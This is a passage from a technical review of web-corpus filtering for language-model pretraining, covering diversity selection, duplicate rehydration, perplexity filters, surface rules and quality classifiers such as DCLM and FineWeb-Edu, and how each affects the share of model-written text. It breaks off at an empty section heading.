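### Selecting for variety

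Some recent methods choose a varied set of documents instead of looking for pairs that are too similar. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared one such method with SemDeDup in *Spokes*. They measured variety with the G-Vendi score, which is based on how each document would change a small model's parameters in training. The score is 1 if every document would push the parameters in the same direction, and 500 if the documents would push them equally in 500 unrelated directions.

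A random sample of 500,000 documents from DCLM, a heavily filtered web corpus, scored 315. SemDeDup raised the score by 7 points, and Spokes, the team's own method, raised it by 489. Spokes gives every document a weight, adjusts the weights over several rounds to increase the score of the whole set, and keeps the documents with the highest weights.

The team then trained billion-parameter models on half of each corpus, chosen in different ways, and averaged their accuracy on ten benchmarks.

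| How the half was chosen | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| SemDeDup | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Spokes | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Spokes with quality scores | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Differences of half a point are small, but SemDeDup gave no benefit on either corpus. That may be partly because the team loosened the threshold until it removed half of the documents, which on FineWeb meant dropping pages with a cosine similarity of only about 0.75. Many of those pages probably covered the same subject without repeating each other. The result is evidence against using semantic deduplication to shrink a corpus to a chosen size, but weaker evidence against using it to remove close paraphrases.

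Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, use embeddings instead. Their method builds up a selection in steps, each time adding the documents least like those it already has. If z is the embedding of a candidate document, its score is

ℓ(z) = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

The sum runs over the main directions of meaning in the selection so far. Here zᵢ is how far the candidate points in direction i, σᵢ² is the share of the selection that lies in that direction, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 99% of the selection lies in one direction and 1% in another, a document that points entirely in the first direction scores about 1, and one that points entirely in the second scores about 100.

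On a Common Crawl snapshot, a selected half of the documents scored 21% higher than a random half on the Vendi score. This measure of variety is similar to G-Vendi but was computed here from embeddings. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 48.2%.

Both methods penalize content that is common in the collection. If generated articles cluster in a few directions, the first few get most of the credit and the rest score low. This would push the pass ratio below 1 without anyone having to detect model-written text. But neither team labelled documents as human-written or model-written, and three things could weaken the effect. A generated article on an obscure subject would score well, because the score depends on how rare the content is. Human-written documents that express common views would score low, just as common generated ones do. Favoring unusual documents also favors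 junk, as the leftover text from 2013 shows, so these methods need another filter to remove it. Ma and colleagues started from text that had already passed surface rules, and Spokes did best when the team combined it with quality scores.

### Giving copied documents their weight back

Developers can also remove duplicates but use the number of copies to decide how often to train on the text. *FineWeb2* calls this rehydration. Its pipeline removes duplicates across all snapshots in each language and records how many copies each surviving document had. Documents with certain numbers of copies then appear several times during training.

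An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024) repeated each document a fixed number of times depending on how many copies it had. A document with two to five copies appeared three times, one with 6 to 100 copies five times, one with 101 to 1,000 copies eight times, and one with more than 1,000 copies ten times. A statement that 2,000 people posted would therefore count ten times, which restores some of the difference between a widely shared text and a unique one, but far from all of it.

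The FineWeb2 team objected that the most-copied pages are generally of poor quality. They based their weights on how many documents their later filters removed at each number of copies. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and the 0.1% with the most copies, and a smaller share of those in between. The same U-shaped pattern appeared in most of the languages the team checked, which supports what Penedo and colleagues had found in the 2013 snapshot.

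Rehydration gives a weight of 10 to the number of copies with the lowest removal rate, a weight of 1 to any number with a removal rate above the average, and weights in between to the rest. In tests on nine languages, it generally improved the trained models, including in languages where removing duplicates had helped little on its own.

Other teams have adopted the idea. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, takes its weights from FineWeb2. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to documents with more copies but caps the weight of very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies a related idea to repeated passages within documents. It factors in each passage's frequency and length instead of always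 keeping one copy.

Rehydration mostly raises the weight of text that people reprint and pages that have stayed online for years, probably including those from news agencies, public bodies and long-established reference sites. Freshly generated articles have no copies and stay at a weight of 1, so the model-written share falls. Suppose global duplicate removal leaves 80 human and 20 model-written pages, and half of the human pages and two of the model-written ones had enough copies to get a weight of 5. The human pages then count as 240 and the model-written ones as 28, so the model-written share drops from 20% to about 10%.

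The scheme separates old or widely shared text from the rest, which happens to favor human text because most model-written pages are still new. Many human writers gain nothing from it. If a nurse writes a new post about her ward, nobody reprints it, and Common Crawl has fetched it only once, it gets the same weight as a generated article published that day.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) instead counts how many separate datasets contain a near-duplicate of a document. It treats a page's being kept by several teams with different pipelines as a sign of quality. This also favors older pages, which have had time to enter more datasets. Generated pages that stay online will also accumulate copies in later crawls and datasets, so both kinds of weighting will do less to hold down the model-written share as those pages age.

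## Perplexity filters and rules about surface form

Perplexity filters and surface rules evaluate each page on its own, unlike duplicate removal. A perplexity filter scores a page by how well a language model predicts its text.

The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token based on the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives the four words in "The boiler lost pressure" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 2.3, 4.6, 1.6 and 0.7. Their average is 2.3, so the perplexity is exp(2.3), or 10. The perplexity would also be 10 if the model chose between ten equally likely words at each step. In "The boiler lost heart", the last word might have a probability of 0.00005, which would raise the perplexity to 100.

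### Sorting a crawl by its likeness to Wikipedia

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, used perplexity to sort Common Crawl pages. They trained a separate n-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a token from how often short sequences occurred in its training text, and these models used only the previous four tokens. They were cruder than a neural language model but fast enough to score a whole snapshot.

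They then divided the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity, called the head (lowest), middle and tail (highest). News and other well-written text mostly landed in the head, and lists of keywords got high perplexity. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums. Word representations that the team trained on the English head scored 77.9 on a word analogy test, against 62.0 for the tail.

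Wenzek and colleagues kept the tail because some of it could be useful. Other teams do delete high-perplexity pages. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the crawl for translated sentences, describes the same pipeline as keeping only documents with low perplexity. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA set an n-gram perplexity threshold of 5,000 in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024). *LegalOne* (2026), on models for Chinese law, scores documents with a neural model and treats a perplexity above 30 as a sign of noise. The two thresholds are not comparable because the scoring models differ, but both flag the least predictable text.

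### Why neural models find model-written text predictable

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, so another model trained on similar text can often predict its choices. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity than human ones under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The human answers also had a long tail of high perplexity values. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports the same difference for several small models and uses it to detect model-written text.

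Three other papers give figures. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) scored 200 samples with GPT-2. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) used two Llama models to score human text and the models' own output. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal stories written by people with three commercial models' rewrites of them.

| Model-written text | Scoring model | Human perplexity | Model-written perplexity |
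|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* | GPT-2 | 40.0 | 30.2 |
| Smaller Llama model's own output | Same model | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Larger Llama model's own output | Same model | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 rewrites | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet rewrites | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 21.8 |

The perplexity gap between human and model-written text is largest when a model scores its own output, which a web filter would rarely do. With a different scoring model, the two kinds of text overlap heavily. In the GPT-2 samples, the standard deviation was 19 for human text and 12 for model-written text, both larger than the difference between the averages. Having a model rewrite human text also lowered its perplexity, by 4% to 23% depending on the model.

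Model-written text also varies less in perplexity than human text. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) found that synthetic text had perplexities between 0 and 14 under a Llama model, while human text ranged from 0 to over 100. A filter that removed everything above 14 would therefore remove only human text from that collection. But most of the human text also had low perplexity, so removing the most predictable pages would remove human text too.

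The gap may be smaller for the newest models. He and Govindan found that the median page from Wix's old site builder had a Binoculars score of 0.86, and the median page from the September 2026 version had a human-like 0.97. Test sites written by five other recent models had median scores between 0.94 and 0.98. Results from 2023 may therefore no longer hold. But Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a second measure of how surprising the text should be, so these scores don't prove that plain perplexity has risen too.

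### N-gram models may give a different ranking

An n-gram model of the CCNet type scores text only by how common its short sequences are in Wikipedia. It doesn't measure whether an article stays on its subject or follows a familiar outline, both of which help a neural model predict generated prose. None of the perplexity figures above came from such a model, so the evidence on how n-gram filters affect model-written text is indirect.

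Some of that evidence suggests that simple statistics and neural models can give conflicting results. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* also compressed its samples with gzip, which saves space by shortening repeated strings. The human texts shrank to 54% of their original size and the model-written ones to 59%, although GPT-2 had found the model-written texts more predictable. The paper attributes this to language models choosing predictable words at each step but drawing on a wider vocabulary. However, gzip measures repetition within a text, not likeness to Wikipedia. It also compresses short texts less well, so a difference in length could produce the same result.

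*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) measured how many token sequences in a text never occur in a model's training data. For sequences of up to four tokens, text from Pythia, an older family of open models, differed only slightly from human text. An n-gram filter works with sequences of about this length, so it might barely distinguish the two.

Studies disagree on whether synthetic text uses short sequences (n-grams) more or less evenly than human text. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* found that synthetic text concentrates too heavily on some n-gram features. *CodePMP* (2024), which generated data for training models that judge answers, found that n-grams were more evenly spread in its synthetic text than in human text. The choice of model and prompts probably affects this evenness more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

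An n-gram model trained on Wikipedia would probably put most model-written articles in the head or middle, because the web contains many comments, price lists and broken fragments that would score worse. The boiler article might score better than a generated sales page, because explanations of how things work are closer to Wikipedia in vocabulary. If most model-written articles do fall in the head or middle, removing the tail would raise the model-written share, even if an n-gram model can't distinguish a chatbot's article from a careful human one.

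### The direction depends on which end is cut

Suppose a crawl has 300 pages, 75 of them model-written, and a developer sorts all the pages by perplexity into three groups of 100. The most predictable group contains 48 model-written pages, the middle group 21 and the least predictable group 6. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the neural measurements.

| Pages kept | Model-written | Human | Model-written share | Pass ratio |
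|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable third | 48 | 52 | 48% | 2.8 |
| Middle third | 21 | 79 | 21% | 0.8 |
| Least predictable third | 6 | 94 | 6% | 0.2 |
| All but the least predictable third | 69 | 131 | 35% | 1.6 |
| All but the most predictable third | 27 | 173 | 14% | 0.5 |

Filtering on the same scores can therefore nearly double the model-written share or cut it to a quarter. Many filters remove only the least predictable text, which raises the share.

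The pass ratio for the middle third is the least certain result. It is below 1 here because most model-written pages are more predictable than the typical human page. If newer models write text of about average perplexity, 50 of the 75 model-written pages might fall in the middle group, and the pass ratio for keeping only that group would be 3. A filter that keeps a narrow band of perplexity could remove most model-written text or keep nearly all of it, because that text varies less than human text.

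### Which band trained the best models

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested which range of perplexity makes the best training data. They took part of the May 2022 Common Crawl snapshot, already cleaned by rule-based filters, and split it into passages of 2,048 tokens. They used reference models of different sizes to measure each passage's perplexity, then trained new models on the passages with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, keeping 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the passages.

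With the largest reference model, keeping the middle half improved the new model's perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Keeping the most predictable passages was never the best choice.

In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller reference model, with 125 million parameters, and judged the results on 33 question-answering tasks. They tested two collections, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 kinds of text, and only 16% of it comes from general web pages. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, is 81% Common Crawl.

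On the Pile, keeping the least predictable half worked best and raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 18.6 to 20.7. On Dolma, keeping the middle half worked best and raised the score from 19.2 to 19.8. The best half may differ because unpredictable text in a web crawl contains more junk than unpredictable text in a curated collection. The team concluded that a method that helps one mix of sources can harm another.

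Ankner and colleagues also found that perplexity on held-out text is a poor guide to a model's abilities. For a billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, pruning worsened held-out perplexity from 7.8 to 8.5 but improved task scores. Marion and colleagues relied mainly on held-out perplexity, so this result weakens the case for the exact band they chose. Both studies still favored the middle half for web text, despite using different measures.

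A filter that keeps the middle half of the text by perplexity removes the most predictable quarter, so it should reduce the share of model-written text if that text is concentrated there. Neither study tested this. The snapshot that Marion and colleagues used predates ChatGPT, so the predictable passages they removed were probably boilerplate and stock phrases. The best range to keep could be different for a 2026 crawl, because its most predictable text includes many fluent articles.

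Ankner and colleagues trained the reference model on a random sample of the same collection it then scored. If the collection were a recent crawl, that sample would include model-written pages. As their share grew, the model should assign them lower perplexity, and a filter that removes the lowest-perplexity pages would then remove more of them.

Work on code also casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of quality. *SynthCoder* (2025) removes the lowest and highest 5% of its code samples by perplexity, on the grounds that a model has already learned the most predictable ones and the least predictable ones contain more errors. But *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that perplexity did not identify the code samples that helped a model most.

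### Alternatives to perplexity

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced the language model with a table of token frequencies. They count how often each token occurs in the whole corpus and divide by the total number of tokens, which gives the token's prior, p(x). For each document, they then compute

μ = mean of log p(xᵢ)

σ = standard deviation of p(xᵢ)

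The method discards documents whose μ or σ is far from the median for the corpus. It relies on ordinary sentences mixing very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer ones in fairly steady proportions. A page of mostly blank lines or foreign characters has an extreme μ, and a list of nouns with no grammar has an unusual σ.

On a corpus of 6 billion tokens, the method took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU hours for a perplexity filter. It also gave better average results on 20 benchmarks. When each method removed 10% of the documents, nearly half of the ones the perplexity filter removed also had an extreme μ.

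Seo and colleagues did not measure how often model-written pages pass the filter. A generated article in ordinary sentences should be close to the median on both measures, while the keyword lists and fragments that the method removes are mostly not written by chatbots. The pass ratio is therefore probably above 1. The method also adapts to the corpus. When they added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter classed nearly all of it as noise, but it accepted much more once the Chinese text exceeded 20%. If model-written pages had an unusual mix of words, the median would likewise move toward them as their share grew.

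In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) compared 90 existing language models to find websites where the models that predicted the text better also did better on benchmarks. They then selected text from those sites and similar pages. In tests with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method did about as well as a leading quality classifier or better. Because it doesn't favor text just for having low or high perplexity, its effect on the share of model-written text would depend on which sites it selected.

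### Rules about surface form

Surface rules need no language model. Many pipelines, including Dolma's, combine rules from C4 with rules that DeepMind wrote for the training data of Gopher, its 2021 language model. He and Govindan used a relaxed version of Dolma's rules to remove pages without continuous prose before they looked for model-written sites. The table lists most of their rules.

| Feature | The page fails if |
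|---|---|
| Length | It has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Word length | The median is under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Common words | It has fewer than two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" |
| Letters | Fewer than 80% of its words contain letters |
| Symbols | It has more than one symbol per ten words |
| Bullet points | Over 90% of lines start with one |
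| Ellipses | Over 30% of lines end with one |
| Repeated lines | Over 30% of lines are duplicates |
| Repeated phrases | The most common two-word phrase makes up over 20% of the text |

C4's punctuation rule deletes every line that doesn't end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. Dolma also rejects a page if this rule deletes more than half of its lines. He and Govindan left out the page-level rule because it removed many valid pages whose menus and footers had survived text extraction. Parmar and colleagues reject a page only when more than 85% of its lines lack end punctuation.

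The boiler article passes all these rules because its full sentences have the end punctuation and the common words. A forum reply about the same problem might read "same here, mine's a 2014 combi, bled all rads, still dropping". It has 11 words, no full stop and none of the eight common words, so it would fail three rules if it were the only text on a page. A thread of fifty such replies would be long enough, but the punctuation rule would delete nearly every line. Recipes, timetables and poems can fail for similar reasons.

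Generated pages can fail a rule about end punctuation, because chatbots tend to use headings and short bullet points, which often have no full stop. A generated page with ten paragraphs, six headings and twenty bullet points would lose 26 of its 36 lines and fail Dolma's version of the rule. It would pass the version Parmar and colleagues used, because only 72% of its lines lack end punctuation.

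The rules also don't check whether a text is true or useful. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran generated code with deliberate errors through a public pipeline for cleaning code. Two-thirds of the generated samples had defects, but the pipeline kept 93.6% of the generated code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, a pass ratio of about 0.99. These rules are for code, so the result doesn't show how rules for prose treat chatbot articles.

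### How much surface rules can change the share

He and Govindan report how many pages remained after each filter in a 2014 sample and in another from 2020 to 2026. The first three rows show shares of all the starting pages.

| | 2014 | 2020–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 62.2% | 92.1% |
| At least 200 tokens | 23.2% | 32.0% |
| Passes the relaxed Dolma rules | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| Pass rate of the Dolma rules alone | 79% | 85% |

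The newer sample's higher pass rate is consistent with model-written pages passing more often than human ones, but the samples also differed in other ways before the rules ran. Web design changed between the two periods, which affects how much of a page's menus and footers ends up in the extracted text. The share of pages with English text also rose from 62% to 92%.

Model-written pages are also unlikely to account for the whole rise. If human pages still passed at the 2014 rate of 79% and every model-written page passed, about 26% of the newer sample would have to be model-written to bring the overall rate to 85%. But He and Govindan classed only 7.3% of the newer sites as mostly model-written. Under the same assumptions, if 7.3% of the pages were model-written, they would raise the pass rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The method misses many model-written sites, but much of the sample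 also predates ChatGPT.

The 2014 figure is still useful because it gives a pass rate for text that almost certainly came from people or simple template software. If human pages pass 79% of the time, the pass ratio of these rules can't exceed 1/0.79, or about 1.26. At that limit, the model-written share of a crawl would rise only from 33% to 38%. To isolate the effect of authorship, someone would have to run the rules on human and model-written pages from the same snapshot.

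This limit applies only to relaxed rules on pages that are already long enough. The minimum-length rule removed far more, leaving about 37% of the English pages in the 2014 sample and 35% in the newer one. Stricter rules on unfiltered text could also have a larger effect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), one repetition filter left only 45% of a raw web collection. If nearly all of that collection was human-written, the filter's pass ratio could be as high as 2.2. In the same paper, models trained with large amounts of computing power did best on the unfiltered collection, which gives developers a reason to loosen such rules.

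## How text-quality classifiers are trained

The quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard about nine-tenths of the text they score. Developers train them in two ways. A reference-set classifier learns to distinguish a chosen collection of texts from ordinary web pages, and a rating classifier learns to predict the scores a large language model would give. A language model's preferences can influence the classifier through the reference texts or the ratings.

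### Learning from a reference set

To build a reference-set classifier, developers label the chosen texts as positive examples and a random sample of web pages as negative ones. They train a small model to tell the two apart, then run it on every page in the crawl. Each page's quality score is the model's estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference set.

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a text-quality classifier. According to Penedo and colleagues, the positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. People wrote practically all of this text, because the web held almost no chatbot prose at the time. RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, used Wikipedia as its standard for quality.

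Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained their classifier for DCLM on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 random web pages. Of the positive examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, which Ma and colleagues describe as synthetic. The other 100,000 came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team joined each question to its highest-voted answer, which had to have a score of at least 5. Model-generated text therefore makes up half of the positive examples and a quarter of the training set.

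They compared this reference set with three human-written ones, including an approximation of GPT-3's. For each set, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The middle column below shows the average score on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0. MMLU is a four-option test of school and university subjects, so guessing scores 25%.

| Reference set | 22-task average | MMLU |
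|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The comparison did not test OpenHermes and the Reddit explanations separately, so it can't show whether the model-written half caused the gain. Both halves are questions and answers on a wide range of topics, and most of the benchmarks are also questions, so the format alone could explain much of the difference.

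The strictness of the filter also mattered, as keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% with the same reference set lowered the average to 38.7. Li, Fang and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of little use for identifying good training text. They chose their classifier by the benchmark scores of models trained on the pages it selected, not by its agreement with readers.

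### What a word-based classifier can learn

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a program that learns a list of numbers for every word and every pair of adjacent words. It averages these lists over a page and converts the average into a probability. With only two classes, the calculation reduces to a single weight w for each word or pair:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−mean of w))

A word or word pair gets a positive weight if it is evidence that a page came from the reference set, and a negative weight if it is evidence that the page came from the ordinary web. A page whose weights average 0 scores 0.5, and one whose weights average 2 scores 0.88.

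The boiler article has 600 words and 599 pairs of adjacent words. Changing one word in the middle alters only three of these 1,199 items, so the score hardly changes. The article would score almost the same if it told readers to close a valve they should open. Rewriting it in another style would change most of the items. The classifier can therefore learn vocabulary, subject matter and short turns of phrase, but not whether an explanation is correct or whether its paragraphs follow from one another.

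Word pairs let the classifier detect phrases such as "for example" and "this means", which are common in explanations written by both people and chatbots. Using word pairs as well as single words raised the 22-task average from 40.0 to 41.0.

The classifier can also learn accidental differences between the two sets. At least one of the headings "See Also" and "References" appears in 90% of Wikipedia articles, so Li, Fang and colleagues deleted both from their Wikipedia examples. Otherwise, the classifier could have recognised the articles by these headings rather than by their prose.

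The fastText classifier did better than more elaborate methods in a smaller test with billion-parameter models. The 22-task average was 27.5 without a quality filter and 30.2 with fastText. It was 29.0 when keeping text with low perplexity, 27.2 with a classifier based on embeddings, and 26.1 when keeping pages from the most-linked fifth of sites. Those sites hold less model-written text than other sites.

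### Learning from a language model's ratings

Developers could instead ask a language model to judge every page. Li, Fang and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They asked it whether each page was well structured, informative and free from harmful content, and used the probability of "yes" as the page's score. Filtering this way gave a result of 28.6, which was lower than fastText's, and took much more computation.

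A rating classifier needs the large model only for a sample of pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages for educational value. In the prompt, the points on the 0-to-5 scale add up:

- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts.
- The second is for material that bears on education but may be superficial or disorganised.
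- The third is for coherent text that introduces ideas from a school curriculum.
- The fourth is for text like a textbook chapter, in a clear and consistent style.
- The fifth is for outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow.

The team found that having the model add points for each criterion worked better than asking it for a single overall grade. They also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

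The FineWeb-Edu classifier converts each page into an embedding with an existing small model, then uses a linear formula to predict Llama's rating from the embedding. The formula was fitted on 410,000 of Llama's ratings and tested on the rest. Its output is rounded to the nearest whole number, so a page scoring 2.6 passes the threshold of 3. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb, and 57% compared with 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

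On the test pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% for identifying which pages met the threshold. F1 combines the share of selected pages that should pass with the share of passing pages that the classifier selects. But the test treated Llama's ratings as correct. If Llama rated fluent pages one point too high, a classifier that reproduced the error would get a higher F1 score than one that corrected it.

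Some preference for polished prose in these ratings is deliberate, because the prompt's criteria include coherence and clear writing. Llama may also rate text higher for resembling its own writing, which is unintended. The F1 score can't separate the two effects.

### Combining several classifiers

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers mostly select different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, NVIDIA's report on a 6.3-trillion-token corpus, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran both on a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.4 million documents selected by at least one classifier, both selected 10.1%, only DCLM's selected 54.4%, and only FineWeb-Edu's selected 35.4%. This low agreement suggests that the two classifiers do not measure the same general quality.

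Su and colleagues combined three classifiers to get more text. They had two large models, one from Mistral and one from NVIDIA, rate the same 460,000 pages that Llama had rated, and trained a classifier on each model's ratings. The third was DCLM's classifier. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier because of the license on Llama's ratings.

Each of the three classifiers sorts the documents into twenty tiers of about 5% each, numbered from 0 to 19, and a document gets the highest of its three tier numbers. The top tier would hold 5% of the documents if the classifiers agreed perfectly, and 15% if they never agreed on a top-tier document. In the finished corpus, the top tier held 12.6% of the tokens.

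To measure how useful each tier was for training, the team continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture with extra text from one tier at a time. They used the results on nine tasks to group the twenty tiers into five quality levels. In a separate comparison on 13 snapshots, the combined classifiers labeled 25% of tokens as high-quality, while single classifiers selected 8% to 14%. Models trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 on ten tasks, slightly above the 58.0 to 59.0 for the single classifiers.

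Taking the highest score lets a page through if it passes any one of the three classifiers. Suppose each classifier passes 10% of human pages, and that DCLM's passes 20% of model-written pages while the other two pass 10%. If their decisions are independent, 27% of human pages and 35% of model-written pages pass at least one. Model-written pages are then 1.3 times as likely to pass as human pages, compared with twice as likely under DCLM's classifier alone. Combining classifiers weakens a bias that only one of them has. If all three were twice as likely to pass model-written pages, the combination would still be 1.8 times as likely to pass them.

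Classifier scores also replace some of the surface rules. Su and colleagues found that their usual rules and perplexity filter removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high-quality, so they apply those filters only to lower-scoring pages. In their tests, this raised MMLU from 54.1% to 57.5%, while the average on other tasks barely changed. A forum thread without full stops can stay in the corpus if a classifier scores it highly, which gives the classifier more influence over which pages are kept.

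The team describes its approach as a cycle in which better data produces better language models, which produce better quality scores and synthetic text for the next corpus. Any bias in these scores could also carry over from one generation of models to the next.

### Where model preferences enter

| Classifier | Reference texts | Models that rated pages | Where model preferences can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
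| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, Reddit-linked pages | None | Neither |
| DCLM | Half OpenHermes, half Reddit explanations | None | Examples |
| FineWeb-Edu | None | Llama 3 | Ratings |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM's | One Mistral and one NVIDIA model | Both |

Many teams have reused or adapted these classifiers. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI tried both public classifiers for an earlier model family and used DCLM's to choose web text for a late stage of training. The institute set a looser cutoff than DCLM did, keeping about 66% of the web text from the main stage. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, describes an educational classifier modeled on FineWeb-Edu's and several fastText classifiers, whose accuracy varied widely with their training examples. FineWeb2-HQ, a version of FineWeb2 in 20 languages, was filtered using embeddings. *Enhancing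 Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that its selection matched the unfiltered baseline with as little as 15% of the tokens.

*MoganBert-TR* shows how a language model's ratings can be used indirectly to train a word-based filter, in this case for a Turkish corpus. The language model rated about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. FastText, the word-based classifier, predicted these ratings with only 54% accuracy. A Turkish version of BERT, a slower neural model, got 71% exactly right and 94% right to within one point, but it could process only about 97 documents a second. The team used BERT to make 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions, then trained fastText on them. The new filter ran about 90 times faster and agreed with BERT on 94.4% of unseen documents, though BERT only approximated the language model's ratings.

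Developers also differ in how they use the scores. *Olmo 3* builds the web portion of its corpus, Dolma 3, by dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeating the highest-scoring text up to seven times. A single cutoff for the whole crawl would favor the topics that score highest. Ranking within topics prevents this because the developers set each topic's share separately. Any bias toward a style remains within each topic, and repeating the highest-scoring text strengthens it.

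### Better benchmark scores without a closer match

Developers often explain reference-set filtering as a way to find more text like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* by filtering RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, with several reference sets. These included DCLM's combination, a collection of knowledge-rich web pages called KnowledgePile, and OpenOrca, whose answers came from GPT models. The researchers kept smaller and smaller fractions of the highest-scoring pages and trained a 350-million-parameter model on each selection.

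As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the science test, generally rose. The models usually got better at predicting the reference set at first, then got worse. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference set, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Both measures kept improving only when the team used ARC-Easy as the reference set.

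Their explanation starts from what an ideal classifier would compute. If p_ref(x) is the probability of a text x in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the web, the score is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

The filter selects text that is more common in the reference set than on the web, even if other text is more typical of the reference set. Suppose texts like A make up 40 in every million reference texts and 40 in every million web pages, while texts like B make up 10 and 1. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.91, although the reference set has four times as many texts like A.

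To check this, the team scored KnowledgePile with its own classifier and divided it into tenths by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the highest-scoring tenth but made prediction of the lowest-scoring tenth much worse. The filter had in effect also discarded the part of the reference set that most resembled the web. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while training on all of it did not.

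Filtered text can be more useful than the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues selected the top 20% of the crawl with OpenOrca as the reference set, then used that selection as the reference set for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% had 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. They also tried a method that imitates the reference set as closely as possible. A model trained with this method predicted OpenOrca better than one trained on the classifier's selection, but its benchmark accuracy was lower.

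Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether the scores measure quality in general. They proposed that a model trained on a cleaner text collection should predict even a dirtier collection better than a model trained on the dirtier one. This mostly held when they damaged documents by shuffling their tokens, but not when they ranked pages by quality score. Models trained on middling pages predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that 5%. The researchers conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

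Even a good physics textbook could fail this definition of quality, because reading physics may not help a model predict shop pages. The experiments used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, relied mainly on the ARC-Easy benchmark, and did not separate style from subject.

The classifier's response to length is more direct evidence that superficial features matter. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than the typical web page, and the classifier learned to score short documents higher. The bias went away only when the team matched the lengths of the web examples to those in OpenOrca.

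### When polished prose gets a high score

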